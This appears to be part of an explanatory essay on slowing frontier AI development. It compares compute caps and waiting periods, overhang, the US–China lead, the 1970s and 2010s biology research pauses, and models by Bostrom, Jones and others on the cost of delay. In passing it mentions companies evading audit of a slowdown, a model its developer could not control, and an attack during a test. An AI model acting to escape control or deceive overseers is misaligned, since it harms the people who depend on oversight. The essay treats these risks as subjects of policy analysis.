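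Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue, so Westover expects them to approve dangerous models, giving companies a misleading endorsement. With no clear standard to hold them to, reviewers might also favour some companies over others.

Even a perfect test of whether a model is safe to release would leave other dangers. Thieves could steal a model that is too dangerous to release, along with the methods used to build it. A developer that waits until a model fails the test may be unable to stop in time. Rivals also have little reason to trust a company's promise to stop later, whereas cutting research compute now is an immediate sacrifice that they can see.

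METR attributed about 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that the company probably also gave its faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this cuts AI's share to less than half. If so, research compute explains much of the acceleration, and capping it should have a large effect.

However, a cap applies equally to useful and reckless experiments. A company could stay below 15% and still build a model it couldn't control. The cap also gives companies a reason to describe capabilities research as safety research, and the two overlap. Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method of logging and auditing isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

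A company willing to make sacrifices for safety might do better to take compute from its customers than to slow its capabilities research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. If developing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, taking compute from customers and spending it early on safety research cuts the chance to 51%, without delaying any new capability. A starting chance of 25% falls to 14%. Among the policies Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point. This counts against Larsen and Dean's plan, which would give customers much of the compute taken from capabilities research. But Gan had to assume how quickly extra compute makes AI safer, which nobody has measured,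 and safety work that depends on people's judgement may need time more than compute.

The choice between caps and other limits may matter less than getting either adopted. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of new models to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) reply that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more effect later. Lifland and Dean would ideally combine the two, but would support whichever was much easier to get into law.

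Westover would start with a cap or a six-month waiting period and use the time to develop a science of risk assessment. This seems the best way to address the weaknesses of both approaches. A cap can work before anyone knows how to test for safety, but people will eventually need a good test to decide when to lift it.

### How a slowdown wears off

Better algorithms weaken every limit on compute because they keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance, by half about every eight months in the estimate Carlsmith cites. This may weaken SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026. It would combine a compute cap with a waiting period from April 2027, but both would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, but in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) they think companies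 could do their research with new models just below that threshold, which would probably already be better than the larger but older models the bill would allow them to use.

That would require faster progress than the estimate Carlsmith cites. If algorithms doubled in efficiency every eight months, it would take almost three years to match an older model that took 20 times as much compute. AI may now be improving algorithms much faster than that, and developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

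A limit can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and ideas that allows a sudden jump when the limit ends. Suppose a one-year ban stops companies from training larger models but not from buying chips or improving algorithms. If their compute grows 2.8-fold in that year, as assumed in ronbodkin's model, and algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient, the first model after the ban could match one trained with about eight times the compute of the last model before it. Developers would be taking a large step, when the evidence on alignment methods supports only small ones. Similarly, a company that suddenly raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% back to 64% would have more than four times as much compute for research.

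Governments could avoid much of this by lifting a limit gradually. Waiting periods also create less of an overhang than a ban on training, because people can test and use each new model before it helps build the next.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position. He is more sympathetic to pacing, which he compares to flattening a curve, but complains that nobody has worked out what it would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

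### Comparing the time with the leads

Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Westover puts the American lead over China at several months. A company that alone waited 60 to 90 days could therefore fall behind its American competitors, but if all of them waited, the United States could probably keep most of its lead over China. A one-year delay could use up the whole lead, and a two-year delay would far exceed it.

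This comparison assumes that China keeps its present pace, which it might not. Chinese companies train their models partly on answers from American ones, and could also steal American models and methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a domestic slowdown would give them less to copy. If every four months of American slowdown also delayed Chinese companies by two months, an eight-month slowdown would shorten the American lead by only four months.

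Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a lead measured in months is the wrong thing to protect. He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If both companies had equally capable AI, the American one might do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could slow down considerably and still keep up.

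His figures suggest that if both companies now use 64% of their compute for capabilities research, the American one could cut its share to about 18% before it had less research compute than the Chinese one. The proposed 15% cap would leave it with about 80% as much as the Chinese company, so it would fall behind slowly. Its other chips could serve customers and help defend against attacks.

Parrack considers the objection that China could reduce this advantage by pooling its compute. Four such Chinese companies together would have more compute than a single American company. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work.

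Parrack adds that a slower pace may lose less time than it seems, because rushing causes its own delays. Forced pauses, failed training runs and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks or months. A slowdown would also give companies time to improve their security. He argues that the American lead can't be relied on at present, since China or another state could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model.

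### What ended two pauses in biology

Scientists and governments have paused dangerous research before. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, that researchers might create bacteria with new resistance to antibiotics. Scientists largely complied. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the danger of each experiment, but to keep deferring the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared harms did not appear.

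In October 2014, after safety failures at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for some gain-of-function research, namely experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread more easily between mammals. Officials made exceptions for some projects, and lifted the pause in December 2017 when they adopted a new process for reviewing such research. The pause had never applied to privately funded laboratories or other countries, and scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension.

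The recombinant DNA pause lasted about seven months and the gain-of-function pause about three years, so restraint can last long enough to be useful. Both ended when case-by-case review replaced the general pause. The scientists at Asilomar could agree on rules for recombinant DNA quickly because they had practical precautions, such as weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. Nobody has equivalent precautions for superintelligence, so an AI pause of seven months might end with no accepted way to decide what was safe.

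AI companies also have much more to lose by waiting than biologists did in 1974, when there was almost no biotechnology industry and a biologist who held back mainly risked letting someone else publish first. An AI company risks losing its customers and possibly going out of business, and it doesn't depend on government grants that officials could withhold. Both biological pauses left most of the field free to continue, whereas a cap on AI research would affect the main work of some of the world's most valuable companies. But AI is easier for governments to restrict in one respect, because a frontier model needs huge numbers of scarce chips, while gene splicing needed only ordinary laboratory equipment.

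## What is lost by waiting

A strict cap on research compute might delay the most powerful AI by about a year. If safe superintelligence would cure most diseases, some people who could otherwise have lived would die in that year. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how much it reduces the danger and on whether the interests of people not yet born count.

### If everyone who might ever live counts

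*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts with an argument for hurrying. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could be alive at once, and every second of delay in settling these stars would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. It seems to follow that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should speed up technology above all else.

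Bostrom concludes the opposite, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose the future would be good for a billion years. A one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save a hundredth of it on average, as much as a ten-million-year delay would lose. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by more than one in a hundred million.

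The argument works only if lives in the distant future count about as much as lives today. If people discounted the future at a steady 1% a year, a one-year delay would lose about 1% of the future's value, so it would have to lower the risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting, since it makes a person's welfare matter less just because of when they live.

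### If only people alive today count

The answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts effects on people who exist but doesn't consider it a loss if possible people are never born. Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because people who die of old age before the benefits arrive get nothing from them.

About 62 million people die each year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths and give people very long lives, someone who died during a one-year delay would lose about as much as someone killed by a misaligned AI. The delay would then have to lower the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.75 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it allowed.

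If each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, delaying by a year saves more people on average than it loses as long as the risk is above about 7%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if it would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it would cut it from 2% to 1.8%.

The break-even figure is lower when the risk is high, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. It also depends on discounting and on how good life would be afterwards. The table shows how many percentage points a one-year delay must take off the risk to break even, if the risk starts at 20% and safe superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years.

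| Life after safe superintelligence | No discounting | 3% discount a year |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 0.5 | About 0 |
| Twice as good | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ten times as good | 0.6 | 2.7 |

Discounting makes distant centuries worth less compared with the next year of ordinary life, so someone who expects life to be no better after advanced AI arrives has little reason to hurry. If life would be much better, discounting strengthens the case for hurrying, because everyone would want the improvement soon, including people who are not about to die.

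The figure also falls if some of the benefits would arrive anyway. If treatments developed with weaker AI prevented half of the deaths during the delay, 0.75 would fall to just under 0.4. That is unlikely within a year or two, since treatments have to go through trials, but more plausible over decades. A limit on training that let hospitals and drug companies keep using existing models would delay fewer cures than a limit on all uses of AI.

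### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom (2026) examines the person-affecting case in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will die without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because people who decline to build superintelligence will still die.

In the simplest version of the model, people can only launch superintelligence immediately or never. They have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence is safe, it keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

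People could also wait, so Bostrom next assumes that research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The launch date that gives the highest life expectancy is then

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁))

Here *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a safe launch. If the formula gives a negative number, it is best to launch immediately. These are some of the results:

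| Share of risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. When research is very fast, people don't need to wait long, and when it achieves almost nothing, they gain little by waiting.

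Many of these delays are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 remaining years. But most people die late in life, and his figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only 0.75% of the population a year. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age, but the best wait is still years rather than months.

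The best wait in the same case depends heavily on the other assumptions. Discounting at 3% a year lengthens Bostrom's eight-month wait to 2.6 years. If life after a safe launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best. Adding moderate risk aversion raises the wait to 1.1 years.

Bostrom then lets the rate of research vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have a system that is ready to launch and can study it directly. In one scenario that system exists, and research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Those are the times at which he assumed progress would slow down. The model therefore supports pausing for as long as research is going well, but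 it can't predict how long that will be.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to reach this stage sooner than by default and then pause, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly argues that slowing down is more useful now that researchers have models worth studying. But Bostrom's model assumes that all the danger comes at launch, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test. Rushing to build a more dangerous system to study it may offset much of the safety that the later pause is supposed to provide.

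A late pause also requires a developer far enough ahead to stop. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses its own lead to take precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He accepts that leads are now only a few months. He also lists ways a badly designed pause could do harm, such as pushing research into military programmes, and says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

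### Jones on wealth and survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. In the paper's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity.

As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and staying alive is worth more. They should stop using AI when the ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this case. Jones estimates that Americans now value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times average consumption, so they should use AI until the ratio reaches 10.

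How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because 10 divided by 2 is already less than 6.

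In a second model, people face the whole risk once, when they adopt AI. Jones calculates the highest risk they should accept:

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because wealth can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because the benefit and the loss are both years of life. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mainly on what AI would do for medicine. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not much longer lives should be much more cautious.

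In Jones's model, if AI halves death rates, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk to more than 90%. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* (2003), but it depends on the model's assumption that people must use AI now or never, so refusing it also denies longer lives to every later generation. If people could make AI safer and adopt it later, those generations would still get longer lives, and the argument for patience in *Astronomical Waste* would apply.

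Jones notes that his analysis leaves out delay and spending on safety, among other things. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model to include growth without AI and progress on safety during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pausing. The corrected code shows that a pause is best in some cases.

### Objections to counting only the living

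The philosophical assumption drew the most criticism. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected that the calculation ignores much of what living people want, which may include happy lives for their children, the world not ending, or living in a world they understand. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality.

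Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as a complete ethics, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out, which is what the model assumes.

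Even a little concern for future people greatly lengthens the recommended wait. Another reader recalculated the case with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, in which waiting eight months gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they would give up 10% of that for future generations, they should wait 11 years. The risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%, and they could still expect to live for 1,008 years. Views between caring only about the living and counting everyone equally can support waits of a decade or more.

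Jones raises a related problem with his own model, which treats the certain death of 10% of people and a 10% chance that everyone dies as equally bad. Both give each person the same chance of dying, but only extinction ends humanity's future. Bostrom's simplest calculation has the same feature. By that calculation, killing 90% of people to give the rest 1,400 years each would be an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 140.

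### Consent and fair shares

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent, though a surgeon normally asks the patient before operating. He thinks most people would refuse a gamble of this kind if asked. He accepts that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Judging by the Future of Life Institute's survey, developers would probably not get such a majority in the United States today.

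Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a canal bridge that is opening. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close family members. Almost anyone would refuse. The benefit in this example is trivial, whereas in Bostrom's surgery analogy it is a matter of life and death. Which analogy better fits the choice about AI depends partly on a person's age. A healthy 22-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, so a one-year delay is worthwhile for them if it lowers the risk from AI by a tenth of a percentage point. For an 85-year-old, whose chance of dying is about 9%, the risk would have to fall by several percentage points.

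Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch of advanced AI, so giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the best delay. He rejects the idea that life has little value after about seventy. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

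That argument assumes that the worst-off would receive the benefits. If only half of humanity got the new medicine, launching immediately would still raise average life expectancy at any risk below about 94%, but the other half would take the risk without benefiting. A government that used the needs of the poor as a reason to hurry would therefore have to secure their access to it first.

### Other dangers and the option to wait

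Safe superintelligence might also help prevent nuclear wars and engineered pandemics. Suppose such dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and safe superintelligence would remove them. For someone who counts all future people, a one-year delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, far more than the tiny reduction that *Astronomical Waste* requires. For someone who counts only the living, the required reduction would rise from about 0.75 to 0.85 percentage points.

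AI can also add to these dangers. Bostrom warns that systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or raise the risk of war, which is a reason not to stay at that stage for long. A slowdown that began before such systems existed would postpone those dangers too.

Waiting also lets people learn more before they make an irreversible choice. Carlsmith still favours "building the brakes" after allowing for what delay costs people alive now. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 39%, and a year of testing would show which. If people launch immediately, on average 80% of those alive today would benefit. If they test first, they can launch after a year if the risk is 1%, or spend five more years cutting it to 10% if it is 39%. This raises the share to 92%, even after subtracting those who die during the wait. Waiting six years whatever the tests show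 would give about 90%.

Most of the gain in this example comes from reducing the risk, and only about two points come from being able to respond to the tests. Bostrom likewise finds that tests improve expected outcomes by 0.06% to 3.6% over the best fixed pause, though he assumes infrequent tests that can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge will act on bad results. The option to wait also loses its value if a pause becomes permanent or a rival launches first.
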